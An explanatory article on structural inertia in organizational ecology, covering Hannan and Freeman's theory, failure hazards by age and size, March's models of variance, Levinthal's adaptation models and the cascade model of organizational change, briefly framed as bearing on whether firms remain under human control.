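# Structural inertia in organizational ecology and the survival of firms under human control

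## What is structural inertia in the ecology of organizations?

Structural inertia is how slowly an organization restructures itself relative to how fast its environment changes. The concept comes from organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies companies, unions and newspapers much as demographers study people, by counting how many start, how many fail, and at what ages. The field's founding statement was *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman. They set out the theory of structural inertia in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (American Sociological Review, 1984). They argued that selection favors organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do, and that such organizations are hard to change.

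The theory concerns which traits selection favors, so it bears on whether people will keep control of firms. A firm is under human control when identifiable people can understand, approve, stop and answer for what it does. If such firms survive better than firms that have handed their operations to AI, human control can last without deliberate protection. If they survive worse, it can disappear even if most managers want to keep it.

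### Adaptation and selection

In *Social structure and organizations* (1965), Arthur Stinchcombe defined an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to keep accomplishing a specific goal. This definition includes political parties but excludes a committee to elect one candidate, because it dissolves after the vote, and families, because they serve many purposes at once.

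Ecologists usually study an organizational population, which is a set of organizations of one kind, in one place and period, that depend on the same resources, rather than a single organization. Examples in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, a review of the field by Haveman and David (2008), include hotels in Manhattan, day-care centres in Toronto and credit unions in New York. Hannan and Freeman defined a population by its members' common fate, meaning that they should be vulnerable to the same changes in their surroundings. They added that populations are abstractions, and that a researcher may draw the boundary differently for different questions.

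The ecologist collects founding and failure dates for each population, ideally for every organization that ever belonged to it, and tries to explain why the rates of founding and failure rise and fall. These data help show how industries change. Suppose a city has 100 taxi firms that all take bookings by telephone, and twenty years later it has 100 taxi firms, 90 of which take bookings through an app. Perhaps 90 of the original firms rebuilt themselves around the app, or perhaps 90 closed and were replaced by new firms that had used an app from the start. The first process is adaptation, in which a population changes because existing organizations alter themselves. The second is selection, in which a population changes through the founding and failure of organizations. Snapshots of the industry at the two dates would look the same under either process, so the ecologist needs the life histories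 of individual firms to tell which occurred.

In the 1970s most scholars of organizations took adaptation for granted. In what Hannan and Freeman called the adaptation perspective, managers scan the environment for threats and opportunities, work out a strategy, and adjust the organization's structure to match. Hannan and Freeman did not deny that this happens, but they saw no reason to think that it explains all, or even most, of the variety among organizations. They argued that the stronger the pressures that hold an organization's structure in place, the less it can adapt, and the more likely it is that selection explains that variety.

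Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, put the field's classical position more strongly, stating that organizations face heavy inertial pressure as soon as they exist and that populations change largely through births and deaths. They also corrected a common misreading of the field's use of biology. Ecologists borrow mathematical models from population biology because they think some processes in the two fields are similar, and they do not claim that biology explains why a firm fails.

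Hannan and Freeman noted that the contrast between adaptation and selection depends on the unit under study. When old taxi firms close and new ones open, the firms have undergone selection, but the city's taxi trade as a whole has adapted. The ambiguity goes away once a researcher chooses the firm as the unit.

### Where inertia comes from

Hannan and Freeman listed eight obstacles to adaptation in 1977, four inside the organization and four outside it. Haveman and David listed the same eight obstacles three decades later.

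The most obvious internal obstacle to change is sunk cost. A firm that has bought specialized machines and hired specialized staff cannot easily turn them to other work. Leaders also see only part of what goes on in their own organization and of what its units face outside. Hannan and Freeman gave more weight to internal politics. Resources are limited, so a reorganization nearly always takes from some units and gives to others, and the losers resist. The benefits go to the organization as a whole and arrive late, while the conflict starts at once and may be severe enough to make leaders drop the plan.

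The last internal obstacle is precedent. Once members have agreed on procedures and on who has authority over what, opponents of a change can appeal to the agreement as a matter of principle. Many alternatives never come up. Hannan and Freeman remarked, for example, that few research universities would respond to falling enrolment by seriously considering whether to give up teaching.

Outside the organization, law and taxation hinder firms from entering and leaving markets. Economists usually discuss barriers to entry, such as a state licence that creates a monopoly, but Hannan and Freeman thought barriers to exit were just as interesting, because governments sometimes prevent a firm from abandoning an activity. Information about the environment is also expensive, and it costs the most in unstable times, when a firm most needs it. Another constraint is legitimacy, the acceptance an organization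 has won from the people around it, which is an asset that some changes destroy. A public university, for example, would lose much of its legitimacy if it closed its undergraduate programs.

The eighth obstacle is collective rationality. A strategy that is profitable for one firm may stop being profitable once all its rivals adopt it. So even if every firm responds sensibly to a change in the market, the firms together may not end up well suited to it.

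None of these obstacles makes change impossible, and the list includes no estimate of their strength. A defender of the adaptation perspective could accept all eight and reply that managers just have fewer options to choose from. Hannan and Freeman anticipated this reply and granted that it covers some of the obstacles, but they thought it would narrow the inquiry too much and that students of organizations also needed a theory of selection.

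Still, Hannan and Freeman assumed inertia in their 1977 paper. They gave good reasons to expect it, but their models of competition depended on it, so a reader who thought firms were flexible could reject the models. In 1984 they instead treated inertia as a consequence of selection, and tried to derive it from what organizations must be able to do to survive. On this view, even a population that began with many flexible organizations would come to consist mainly of inert ones, because the flexible ones would fail more often.

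### Inertia as relative speed

Hannan and Freeman's 1984 definition of structural inertia is relative to the environment. An organization's structure has high inertia when the organization reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. In everyday use inertia is absolute, so an organization that needs five years to reorganize has more of it than one that needs two. Under the 1984 definition, the five-year organization may be quick enough in a trade where conditions hold steady for twenty years, and the two-year organization is inert if its technology turns over every eighteen months.

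Their example was the semiconductor industry, where technology had changed so fast over the previous two decades that even firms that would have looked remarkably flexible in another industry could not reorganize in time to keep up. These firms had high inertia relative to the pace of technological change, although their inertia was low in absolute terms.

Hannan and Freeman also discussed IBM, which was slow to enter the market for small computers but, as they saw it in 1984, seemed poised to dominate it. The online History of Computer Communications, under *The Minicomputer*, dates IBM's first minicomputer to 1976, when analysts were already forecasting worldwide minicomputer sales of $2.5 billion for the following year. Digital Equipment Corporation came to dominate that business. Still, IBM survived a delay that would have put a smaller company out of business, and its personal computer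 sold very well at first.

Later evidence went against the prediction. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson studied IBM's move into personal computers and found that the company did well while the new business ran as a free-standing unit, but then got into grave difficulties. As the unit grew, it had to share important assets with the old business, which imposed heavy costs on the company. So a large firm may enter a new market late and still be hampered afterwards by its older structure.

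Because structural inertia is relative to the environment, a firm can become more inert without changing at all if its market speeds up. The speed of potential rivals also matters. Where entrepreneurs can build a new organization faster than an old one can reorganize, newcomers will take many of the new opportunities. To test the theory properly, researchers need to measure both how fast organizations restructure and how fast their environment changes, and the second is usually harder to measure.

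### The hazard of failure and the liability of newness

Ecologists express claims about selection, meaning which organizations fail and when, in terms of the hazard of failure, the rate at which organizations still alive at a given moment fail. If 1,000 firms face a constant hazard of 10% a year, 100 fail in the first year, 90 of the remaining 900 in the second, and 81 of the remaining 810 in the third. The number of failures drops each year because fewer firms remain, but the risk to each surviving firm stays the same.

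Among real businesses, the hazard itself falls with age. Van Dyke (2025), in *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024*, cites official US figures showing that 79.6% of businesses survive one year, 50.6% survive five and 34.7% survive ten. The calculation below treats these figures as the history of a single group of 1,000 businesses.

| Period | Alive at the start | Closures | Average hazard per year |
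|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 204 | 20.4% |
| Years 2 to 5 | 796 | 290 | about 10.7% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 506 | 159 | about 7.3% |

Factors other than age also affect these rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) that losses in most industries slowed over time, but that the survival rate in mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction fell by 15.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2016.

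Stinchcombe coined the term "liability of newness" for the higher hazard of failure among young organizations. He attributed it partly to internal problems. People in a new organization have to learn new roles, often among strangers, and he wrote that working out who does what has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency." The other problem he identified was external, since a new organization must win over customers who already know its competitors. Hannan and Freeman added another explanation in 1984. They argued that as an organization ages, its members become better able to reproduce its structure from one day to the next, so its inertia grows and its hazard of failure falls.

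Some researchers instead found that the hazard was low in the first months, then rose, then declined over a long period. They called this a liability of adolescence and attributed it to a honeymoon during which founders live off their initial resources. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, suspected that flawed data produced this pattern. Most earlier studies relied on official registers, which omit ventures that collapse before they are registered.

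Yang and Aldrich analyzed 1,030 ventures from a survey that had screened 31,845 American adults to find people who were starting a business. They counted each venture's age from the founder's first practical step and tracked it through yearly interviews until 2011. About half closed during the study. The hazard of closing was about 0.031 a month at the start, or 31 closures for every 1,000 ventures still going, and it fell steadily to 0.015 by the fortieth month, so there was no early honeymoon period of low risk. (Yang and Aldrich also give 0.026 as the highest rate, which would make the fall less steep but still large.) If the hazard stayed at 0.031 for a year, almost a third of the ventures would close. The comparable peak in an earlier study of registered firms in Munich was 0.018.

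Founders' actions after starting a venture mattered more to its survival than what they started with. Ventures lasted longer when their founders kept raising money, set up working routines and got outside bodies to recognize the business. This fits Stinchcombe's account fairly well, and it fits Hannan and Freeman's emphasis on routine.

A falling hazard does not prove that individual firms become safer with age. If 500 weak firms have a constant hazard of 30% a year and 500 strong ones have a constant hazard of 10%, 200 of the 1,000 fail in the first year, or 20%. The survivors are 350 weak firms and 450 strong ones, and 150 of these 800 fail in the second year, or 18.75%. The average hazard falls because weak firms make up a smaller share of the survivors, even though each firm's own hazard stays the same. Singh and Lumsden raised this problem in 1990, but they noted that Hannan had allowed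 for such hidden differences in one analysis and still found that the hazard declined with age.

Size is a more serious difficulty. Older organizations tend to be larger, and larger ones fail less, so an apparent effect of age may be an effect of size. Haveman and David report that the failure rate of New York credit unions appeared to fall with age, but rose with age once researchers adjusted for size. A study of New York life insurance companies also found that failure increased with age. In 2008 Haveman and David described a consensus that failure rates generally decline with size and increase with age, perhaps with a more complicated pattern in the first years. Yang and Aldrich's falling curve does not overturn this, because it is not adjusted for size and covers only the earliest part of an organization's life. If the consensus is right, Hannan and Freeman cannot use the low failure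 rate of old organizations as evidence that inertia helps organizations survive.

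## Why would selection favor organizations that resist change?

In 1984, Hannan and Freeman began their argument by asking why people set up organizations at all. Someone who wants a job done can hire individuals or put together a temporary group, and either may cost less than a permanent body with offices, ranks and files. Economists usually answered that organizations save money where markets work badly. Hannan and Freeman accepted that this is sometimes true, but they gave more weight to organizations' ability to perform reliably and to account for what they did.

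- Assumption 1: in modern societies, selection favors organizations with high reliability and high accountability.
- Assumption 2: an organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure is highly reproducible.
- Assumption 3: high reproducibility creates strong inertia.
- Theorem 1: selection therefore favors organizations with high inertia.

### Reliability and accountability

Reliability here means low variance in the quality and timing of what an organization delivers, not a high average. A commuter may prefer a bus that takes 30 minutes every day to one that averages 25 minutes but sometimes takes an hour. Hannan and Freeman thought that customers, investors and prospective employees often have the same preference, and will give up a good deal to be sure that something of acceptable quality will be available when they need it.

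Hannan and Freeman claimed that organizations have lower variance than temporary groups, both across producers and over time. A customer who picks a removal firm at random faces a narrower range of outcomes than one who picks a random group of friends with a van. The same firm also does about the same job in March and in October, while the friends may not. Hannan and Freeman based both claims on general reasoning and did not measure either variance.

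In Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theory, an organization is accountable if it can document how it used resources and reconstruct the decisions and rules behind an outcome. It needs only a consistent case that it had proper procedures and followed them, even if that case is dishonest. Hannan and Freeman did not ask whether the case has to be made by people.

They expected the pressure for accountability to be most intense under four conditions:

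- the organization's product is symbolic or carries a lot of information, as in education or branded goods;
- the work involves substantial risk, as in medical care;
- the organization typically has long-term relations with its employees or clients;
- its purposes are highly political.

Parents cannot see how an education turns out before paying for it, and patients often cannot tell whether a bad outcome came from bad care. Both have to rely on credentials, records and procedures.

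People test an organization for reliability and accountability when they are deciding whether to commit something to it. Prospective employees want to know that it manages careers by some rational rule, and investors want to know where their money goes. Hannan and Freeman cited British investors in American railroads, whose demand for such assurance helped create the public accounting profession in the United States. They expected the testing to be toughest when a new organization is raising its first resources, and again when resources shrink, because people who overlooked waste in good years stop overlooking it when services are cut.

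### How reproducing a structure makes it hard to change

To perform reliably, an organization needs nearly the same roles, authority and channels of communication from one day to the next. Hannan and Freeman attributed this stability to institutionalization and standard routines. They thought it unlikely that members would achieve it by meeting every morning and agreeing to recreate the previous day's arrangements, though this is possible in principle.

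Institutionalization means that members come to take the organization's purposes and lines of authority for granted. This saves a great deal of effort. The staff of a hospital ward, for example, do not renegotiate at the start of each shift who may prescribe drugs. But once people value an arrangement for its own sake, precedent becomes an obstacle to changing it, and opponents of a change may delay it for a long time even after losing the argument.

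Routines are patterns of activity that members can repeat on demand. Hannan and Freeman compared them to memory, because an organization can perform its routines without working them out afresh. Routines fade with disuse, so an organization has to use resources to keep them up and can maintain only a limited number. Practicing a routine makes it dependable but also commits staff and equipment to it.

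Some organizations seem to escape structural inertia. Armies have one structure for peacetime and another for war, and unions that spend most years bargaining can switch to running a strike. Hannan and Freeman replied that these organizations switch between stored routines according to stored rules, and that both are hard to change. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who sees a firm behave differently must decide whether it has reorganized or only switched to a routine it already had.

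Selection can favor inertia even if customers and investors don't like it, because they reward reliability and accountability, and inertia comes with both. Barnett and Levinthal (2017), in *Special Issue Introduction*, describe a similar idea in general evolutionary theory, where a disadvantageous trait can spread by "hitchhiking" on a favored one. Theorem 1 therefore depends heavily on Assumption 3. If some organizations could reproduce their structures exactly and still rebuild them quickly when they chose, selection could favor reliability without favoring inertia.

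### A numerical illustration

Low variance in quality can matter more to a firm's survival than a high average. In a hypothetical example, Firm A's quality has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, while Firm B's has a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 15. Each firm's quality is normally distributed and independent from one period to the next. Customers abandon a firm for good the first time its quality falls below 85.

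For firm A, 85 is three standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of falling below it in any period is about 0.1%. For firm B, it is one and a third below, so the chance is about 9%. The table also includes the opposite contest, in which only a score above 125 wins.

| Outcome | Firm A (mean 100, s.d. 5) | Firm B (mean 105, s.d. 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing support in one period (below 85) | about 0.1% | about 9% |
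| Share of such firms surviving 20 periods | about 97% | about 15% |
| Chance of winning in one period (above 125) | about 1 in 3.5 million | about 9% |

After 20 periods, then, nearly all the survivors are firms of type A, although type B delivers better quality on average.

This result depends on the minimum customers will accept. With these numbers, the two firms are equally safe at a minimum of 97.5, because that is half a standard deviation below each firm's mean. At any higher minimum, firm B is safer. So variance does the most damage when a firm's audience, meaning the people and bodies whose support it needs, expects adequate work and punishes failure to provide it. If the audience demands work near or above the usual standard, a reliable firm may consistently fall short.

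Survival also depends on how easily customers forgive lapses. If customers leave only after two bad periods in a row, about 86% of B-type firms last 20 periods, compared with 15% under the stricter rule. Assumption 1 is therefore partly a claim that audiences have moderate minimum standards and do not easily forgive lapses.

### Contests that reward variance

In *Exploration and exploitation*, the organization theorist March (1991) modeled competition in which a firm's reward depends on its rank. He treated performance as a random draw and set one organization against a number of identical rivals. If the organization is just like its rivals, its chance of finishing first is one divided by the number of competitors, including itself. March then varied the mean and variance of its performance to see which combinations gave it a better chance.

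When two organizations compete, the one with the higher average score wins more than half the time, whatever their variances. With two or more rivals, higher variance also helps an organization, and it matters more as the number of rivals grows, until the average becomes irrelevant in the limit of infinitely many rivals. This is because the best score in a large field is likely to be extreme, and an organization with little variance seldom produces an extreme score.

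By the same mathematics, variance hurts an organization that is trying to avoid last place, and it hurts more when there are more competitors. March's argument is therefore compatible with Assumption 1, provided that most organizations survive by avoiding last place. That seems plausible for a dentist or a water company, but much less plausible for firms racing to patent the same drug, where second place may be worth nothing.

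March also considered competitors that can choose how much risk to take. When finishing near the top matters a great deal, organizations with low average performance have reason to gamble, because steady performance will not get them there. Their gambles raise the score that everyone else has to beat, so more capable rivals have to gamble too. Ability and effort may then have little effect on who finishes near the top.

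He applied the analysis to information technology. Where time is critical, he expected the technology mainly to raise a firm's average performance and so improve its competitive position. In many other situations, he expected more data and more detailed analysis to increase the reliability of decisions faster than their quality. A firm using the technology this way would be less likely to come last, but might also be less likely to come first. By contrast, he expected a firm that had just adopted a clearly superior technology to perform better on average but with more variable results, because it was inexperienced with the technology.

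### Why inertia should grow with age

Hannan and Freeman then added a fourth assumption, that an organization's structure becomes steadily more reproducible with age, which they used to explain the liability of newness. Age also helps an organization because outsiders treat long survival as evidence of legitimacy.

Two conclusions follow. Since reproducibility creates inertia, inertia should also increase with age, which is Theorem 2. And since selection favors the reliability and accountability that reproducibility supports, death rates should fall with age, which is Theorem 3. (Hannan and Freeman derived further theorems, including one that attempts to reorganize raise death rates.)

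Theorem 2 has some later support. In *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2015), Hannan and two colleagues represented each organization as a point in a space of structural features, where inertia is slow movement. They reanalyzed data on patents held by specialist biotechnology firms and found that older firms moved more slowly. Patents record what a firm produces, so drawing conclusions about its structure from them depends on conditions linking the two, which the paper sets out.

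Theorem 3 is more doubtful, both because some studies find that failure rises with age once researchers adjust for size and because its derivation has a gap. Assumption 2 makes reproducibility necessary for reliability, but reproducibility may not be sufficient. An old manufacturer can keep the same departments and reporting lines every day and still deliver late because its suppliers have become erratic.

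*Age-Related Structural Inertia* notes that researchers have also drawn the opposite conclusion from inertia, using it to explain why failure rates rise with age. If an organization changes more slowly than its market, the mismatch between them grows every year. Inertia could thus accompany lower failure rates in a stable trade and cause higher ones in a changing trade.

Pólos and Hannan studied the reasoning behind such conflicts in a 2000 report for the Erasmus Research Institute of Management. In classical logic, adding a premise can never overturn a conclusion that already follows, but in theories of age and organizational death it can. An ecologist might conclude from an organization's age that it has good routines and a low risk of failure, then withdraw that conclusion after learning that its market has changed completely. Pólos and Hannan attributed this pattern to the need to reason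 from partial knowledge and built a formal logic that permits it. Under such a logic, Theorem 3 can serve as a default, which holds unless something more specific is known about the organization.

### Checking the derivation

Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues (1994) made the first attempt to check the whole theory in this way, in *A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology*. They translated inertia theory into first-order logic, a formal language in which every statement about "all" or "some" things has an exact form. They argued that inconsistencies are hard to detect in ordinary English, and that a formal version is easier to repair and to draw new hypotheses from. They examined the logical properties of their version and derived new theorems about inertia.

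Read strictly, Assumptions 1 to 3 imply that the organizations favored by selection are inert, but not that inert organizations as a group survive better, because a firm can be both inert and unreliable. This gap can be hard to see when the argument is stated in English, but an invented example shows it. In a population of 80 inert firms and 20 flexible ones, 20 of the inert firms are reliable and fail at 5% a year, while all the other firms are unreliable and fail at 20%. The inert firms lose 13 of their 80 members in a year, or about 16%, compared with 20% for the flexible firms, so Theorem 1 holds with these numbers.

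Suppose that rigidity does some harm of its own, so that the unreliable inert firms fail at 25%. The inert group then loses 16 of its 80 members, or 20%, and its advantage is gone even though all three assumptions still hold. Theorem 1 therefore requires a further assumption that the direct harm of being inert is smaller than the benefit of the reliability that comes with it. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between industries.

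### Conditions that weaken the argument

Hannan and Freeman did not claim that most organizations must be highly inert. They recognized that selection may be too weak to remove the flexible ones. New organizations also keep arriving, and Theorem 2 implies that they will be less inert than existing ones. In turbulent settings, selection may favor organizations that seize new opportunities quickly, an ability that Hannan and Freeman thought competes with reliability and accountability.

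Two decades later, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, stated the main result more carefully. They proved that the median level of inertia increases over time in a closed population, meaning one that no new organization enters. Another invented example shows why this restriction matters. Suppose 600 flexible firms fail at 20% a year and 400 inert firms fail at 10%. After four years with no entry, about 246 flexible firms and 262 inert ones remain, so the typical firm is now inert. If 100 new flexible firms enter each year, and none of them becomes inert, there are about 541 flexible firms after four years, and the inert firms never outnumber them.

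Selection works in the same direction in both cases, but the supply of newcomers differs. If half of the 100 entrants each year were inert from the start, the population would settle at about 500 inert firms and 250 flexible ones. So finding many flexible firms in an industry does not refute the theorem, and a researcher needs to know how many of them arrived recently.

Hannan and colleagues also deduced that selection favors inertia more strongly where organizations are intricate, with many interdependent units, and where their structures are opaque, so that the people who start a change cannot foresee its consequences. Managers of an opaque organization are likely to underestimate how long a reorganization will take, and more of them will begin changes that do serious damage, which firms that resist change avoid.

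Selection for inertia is weaker where organizations have high cultural asperity, meaning a culture that is severe toward arrangements that break its norms, even though one would expect such a culture to make change more dangerous. One possible explanation is that a severe culture deters people from attempting many changes, which leaves less difference between firms for selection to act on.

In March's simulations, turbulence eventually made an organization's beliefs less accurate unless new members replaced old ones. The organization had 50 members who learned from a shared code of beliefs, and the code was updated from members whose beliefs were more accurate. Reality had 30 dimensions, and in the turbulent version each had a 2% chance of flipping in any period. Without turnover, the members and the code converged on the same beliefs, and learning stopped because nobody disagreed with the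 code. The code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than chance. When 10% of members left each period and uninformed recruits replaced them, the code stayed moderately accurate. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some held correct beliefs where the code was wrong.

In the model, the organization without turnover had a problem because it reproduced its beliefs perfectly. The model is about beliefs and does not directly cover roles or authority, but it illustrates one way high reproducibility can become harmful without any visible failure of routine.

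Selection may also work slowly or favor weaker organizations. Barnett and Levinthal describe simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which competition took a very long time to reach a steady state and weak strategies often survived because they had become established early. They also discuss a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on both skill and luck. When luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, the very best results reflect luck more than skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. An industry may therefore be full of inert organizations for reasons unrelated to their reliability.

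### When firms adapt while selection is under way

The 1984 argument treats an organization's structure as more or less fixed while selection acts on it. Daniel Levinthal's 1991 paper, *Organizational Adaptation and Environmental Selection*, treats adaptation and selection as interrelated processes of change, linked by the routines a firm learns. Learning makes a firm's performance more reliable, which improves its chances of survival, but the accumulated routines also make the firm harder to change. On this account, a firm may well have become inert by adapting successfully.

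Levinthal (1997) later modeled the relationship formally in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*. In the model, the value of each feature of an organization depends on its other features. For example, a shop might earn 70 with low prices and self-service, and 90 with high prices and full service, but 40 or less if it made only one of the two changes. If it tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements, it will stay at 70. Levinthal pictured this as a landscape with several peaks, where an organization that moves only uphill ends on a peak near its starting point. An observer would call that organization inert, even though it has adapted as far as it can in small steps.

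Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, used landscapes of this kind to study which firms survive if selection acts while they are still searching for a better arrangement. Each simulated firm had a fixed search strategy, and its performance rose and fell as it tried new arrangements. Selection removed firms based on their current performance, because customers and investors cannot see how well a firm will do in ten years. Levinthal and Posen compared this to judging people partway through childhood, when a slow developer may look weaker than a peer they will later overtake.

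One study found that selection makes fewer mistakes among firms whose search strategies produce reliable results, because their current performance better predicts their future performance. Among firms with erratic search strategies, selection eliminates many that would have done very well. As a result, a population with higher reliability can come to dominate the survivors even if its long-run performance is worse.

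This supports Assumption 1 for a different reason. Hannan and Freeman assumed that selection favors reliability because audiences value it. Levinthal and Posen's model included no such preference, but reliable firms still gained an advantage because selection responds to present performance. Their result also makes Theorem 1 less reassuring. The firms that survive in their model may be worse in the long run than the ones that failed, so survival is poor evidence that an organization's structure was the best available.

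Their firms were only partly inert, since they kept changing what they did but held to a fixed way of searching. Hannan and Freeman saw armies similarly, as having rules for switching between peace and war that are themselves hard to change. Organizational ecologists continued to dispute how much a population changes through such adaptation and how much through new entrants. Barnett's "Red Queen" theory holds that competition makes firms learn, which makes them stronger competitors, and this makes their rivals learn in turn. Peli (2009), in *Fit by Founding, Fit by Adaptation*, found that some of the theory's conclusions contradict those of inertia theory, and used formal logic to reconcile the two by defining environmental change and adaptation more precisely. Red Queen theory still allows for inertia, however. Barnett and Levinthal report evidence that learning under competition improves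 a firm's performance but backfires when conditions change, because the firm has become good at the wrong things.

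## Which features of an organization are hardest to change?

Hannan and Freeman limited their 1984 argument about inertia to core features, those on which an organization's claim to resources rests. They excluded peripheral features, such as delivery vans or the choice of stationery supplier, because a firm can change these without anyone doubting that it will still deliver next week.

Hannan and Freeman illustrated the difference between core and peripheral features with a university. Its teachers constantly change textbooks, which helps keep courses up to date. Replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extremely hard, because the university divides its resources based on the curriculum, and departments that stood to lose would resist. The curriculum also expresses the university's identity, and later researchers used identity as a separate definition of the core.

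### The four core features

Hannan and Freeman listed four core features, starting with the one they thought hardest to change:

1. the organization's stated goals, on which it bases its claim to legitimacy and other resources;
2. its forms of authority, together with the terms of exchange between the organization and its members;
3. its core technology, especially as embodied in capital investment, infrastructure and members' skills;
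4. its marketing strategy in a broad sense, meaning the kinds of clients it serves and the ways it attracts resources.

Hannan and Freeman described this as a rough hierarchy and did not measure the differences between the levels. All four features affect how the organization obtains resources, which may explain the order. Stated goals affect nearly every source of support at once. If a hospice charity announced that it was now a property developer, it would lose its donors, its volunteers and probably its tax status. A change in authority mainly upsets the members, who joined on certain terms. A change in technology wastes machines and training that the organization has already paid for, but customers may not care how it makes the product. Marketing strategy comes last, perhaps because a firm can often add a new kind of customer while keeping the old ones.

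Hannan and Freeman also suggested using the four features to classify organizations into forms. In their view, an organization's initial position on these features commits it to a long-term strategy and to a particular way of depending on its environment. Organizations could change position but rarely did, and doing so seemed to carry a much higher risk of death.

### The periphery

Hannan and Freeman considered organization charts and specific exchanges with outsiders easier to change than the core. Changing these peripheral features, which include the number of subunits, arouses little moral or political opposition among members and raises no fundamental questions about what the organization is.

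Some peripheral features protect the core from uncertainty. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, give joint ventures and interlocking directorates (boards that share a director) as examples. A manufacturer that depends on one supplier might put the supplier's chairman on its board and keep making the same product in the same way.

Changes to an organization's core force changes to its periphery, because peripheral arrangements exist to serve the core. A bakery that supplies supermarkets would need new departments, suppliers and working hours if it decided to run restaurants instead. But it could split its sales department in two and still bake bread for supermarkets.

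Researchers have found it hard to separate core features from peripheral ones in practice. Kelly and Amburgey studied American airlines and treated a merger as peripheral if it joined two direct competitors or extended the airline's market, and as core if it brought in a new product, a supplier or an unrelated business. They report that Singh, House and Tucker, in a study of voluntary organizations, counted changes in service area, sponsorship, goals and structure as core, but the arrival of a new chief executive as peripheral. Haveman examined at least eight core changes among savings and loan associations in California. Two researchers could therefore test the theory on the same firms and disagree about which changes it covers.

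### From a list to a structure

Hannan later gave up the list, writing with Pólos and Carroll in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003) that restricting the theory to a fixed set of features "now seems unfounded." They added that the restriction had not limited researchers, who had claimed a very wide variety of features as core. The list also allowed no exceptions and gave researchers no guidance when they found one.

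They proposed judging a change by how many other changes it sets off. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002), an earlier version of the work, called a change significant when it sets off a cascade of other changes. On this view, the same change can be significant in one firm and trivial in another, depending on how the firm's parts connect. A redrawn organization chart, which the 1984 theory treated as peripheral, can be highly significant.

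The 2003 model starts from an organization's architecture, meaning its official structure rather than its informal culture. Hannan and colleagues represent the architecture as a set of codes. Some codes define the organization's units, and others are rules, such as which unit has authority over which. "Code" here means both a blueprint (as in the genetic code) and a rule of conduct (as in the penal code). The model covers only serious codes, whose violation brings strong sanctions when others notice it.

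One unit is superordinate to another if its choices put binding constraints on the other. This ranking may follow the chain of command or the flow of work, as when a design team's drawings limit what the factory can do.

A hypothetical lender's head office, which sets credit policy for its regional offices, starts requiring a cash-flow forecast in every loan file. A regional office whose files have no forecasts now breaks the rules, although it has done nothing differently. Hannan and colleagues call this an induced violation. To remove it, the regional office tells its branches to collect forecasts from applicants, which makes the branches' application forms noncompliant. The cascade ends when a unit makes an adjustment that causes no further violation.

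In the model, the people making these adjustments take the original change as given, search locally, and stop at the first fix that works rather than looking for the best overall solution. They could in principle ask head office to withdraw the new rule, but this is often very difficult because the constraints run only from head office down to them.

Forgotten rules can lengthen a cascade of changes. The lender may have an old rule that employees who give financial advice must hold a license, which nobody remembers because no branch has given advice for years. If helping applicants write forecasts counts as advice, the branches then discover that most of their staff have no license.

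Hannan and colleagues found a real cascade in Alfred Sloan's account of General Motors, which adopted a plan for a decentralized structure in 1920. The plan set out a middle course between a weak center and rigid command. Sloan wrote that nobody could have deduced from the plan which responsibilities would stay with the divisions. The company had to work this out through later changes to its product policy, financial policy and methods of coordination.

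### Calculating the cost of a cascade

To estimate the length of a cascade, Hannan and colleagues assume that a change in any unit has the same probability, *p*, of inducing a violation in each unit directly below it. In a tightly coupled organization *p* is high, and in a loosely coupled one it is low. They then calculate the centrality of the unit where the change begins:

centrality = *p* × (number of one-step paths down from the unit) + *p*² × (number of two-step paths) + *p*³ × (number of three-step paths) + …

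In matrix form, the centralities of all the units are the sum of *p*ᵏ**R**ᵏ**1** over all *k* ≥ 1. The matrix **R** has a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if unit *i* constrains unit *j*, and a 0 otherwise, and **1** is a column of ones. The entries of **R**ᵏ are the numbers of paths of *k* steps between units.

A unit's centrality equals the expected number of violations that a change in that unit will cause. The expected total time that units spend reorganizing is this number multiplied by the organization's viscosity, the average time a unit needs to remove a violation.

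Suppose that the lender's head office has 12 regional offices directly below it and nothing below them. Each has a 0.5 chance of having to adjust, and an adjustment takes two months on average. The centrality of head office is 12 × 0.5 = 6, so a change there costs an expected 6 × 2 = 12 unit-months, where a unit-month is one month of one unit's time. A regional office with no subordinates has a centrality of zero, and the same change there costs nothing. (The formula counts only the adjustments that a change forces on other units, and leaves out the work of the unit that starts it.)

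If each regional office has three branches, there are 36 two-step paths from head office to a branch, and a violation reaches the end of each with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The branches therefore add 36 × 0.25 = 9 expected violations to the original 6, and the expected total time rises from 12 unit-months to 30.

| Where the change starts | Number of such units | Expected violations | Expected cost in unit-months |
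|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| A regional office | 12 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A branch | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| A unit picked at random | 49 | about 0.67 | about 1.35 |

The 0.67 in the last row is the average centrality of the lender's 49 units. Hannan and colleagues call this average the organization's intricacy and use it to compare organizations when they do not know where a change will begin. They assume every unit is equally likely to start a change. They concede that senior units may well start more changes, but say their theorems would still hold in modified form.

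Total time differs from elapsed time because units can adjust in parallel. If every adjustment took exactly two months, the regional offices would finish within two months and the branches within four, even though the total time would be 30 unit-months. Hannan and colleagues consider both measures promising, but they concentrate on total time because they model change unit by unit, and total time is simpler to use that way.

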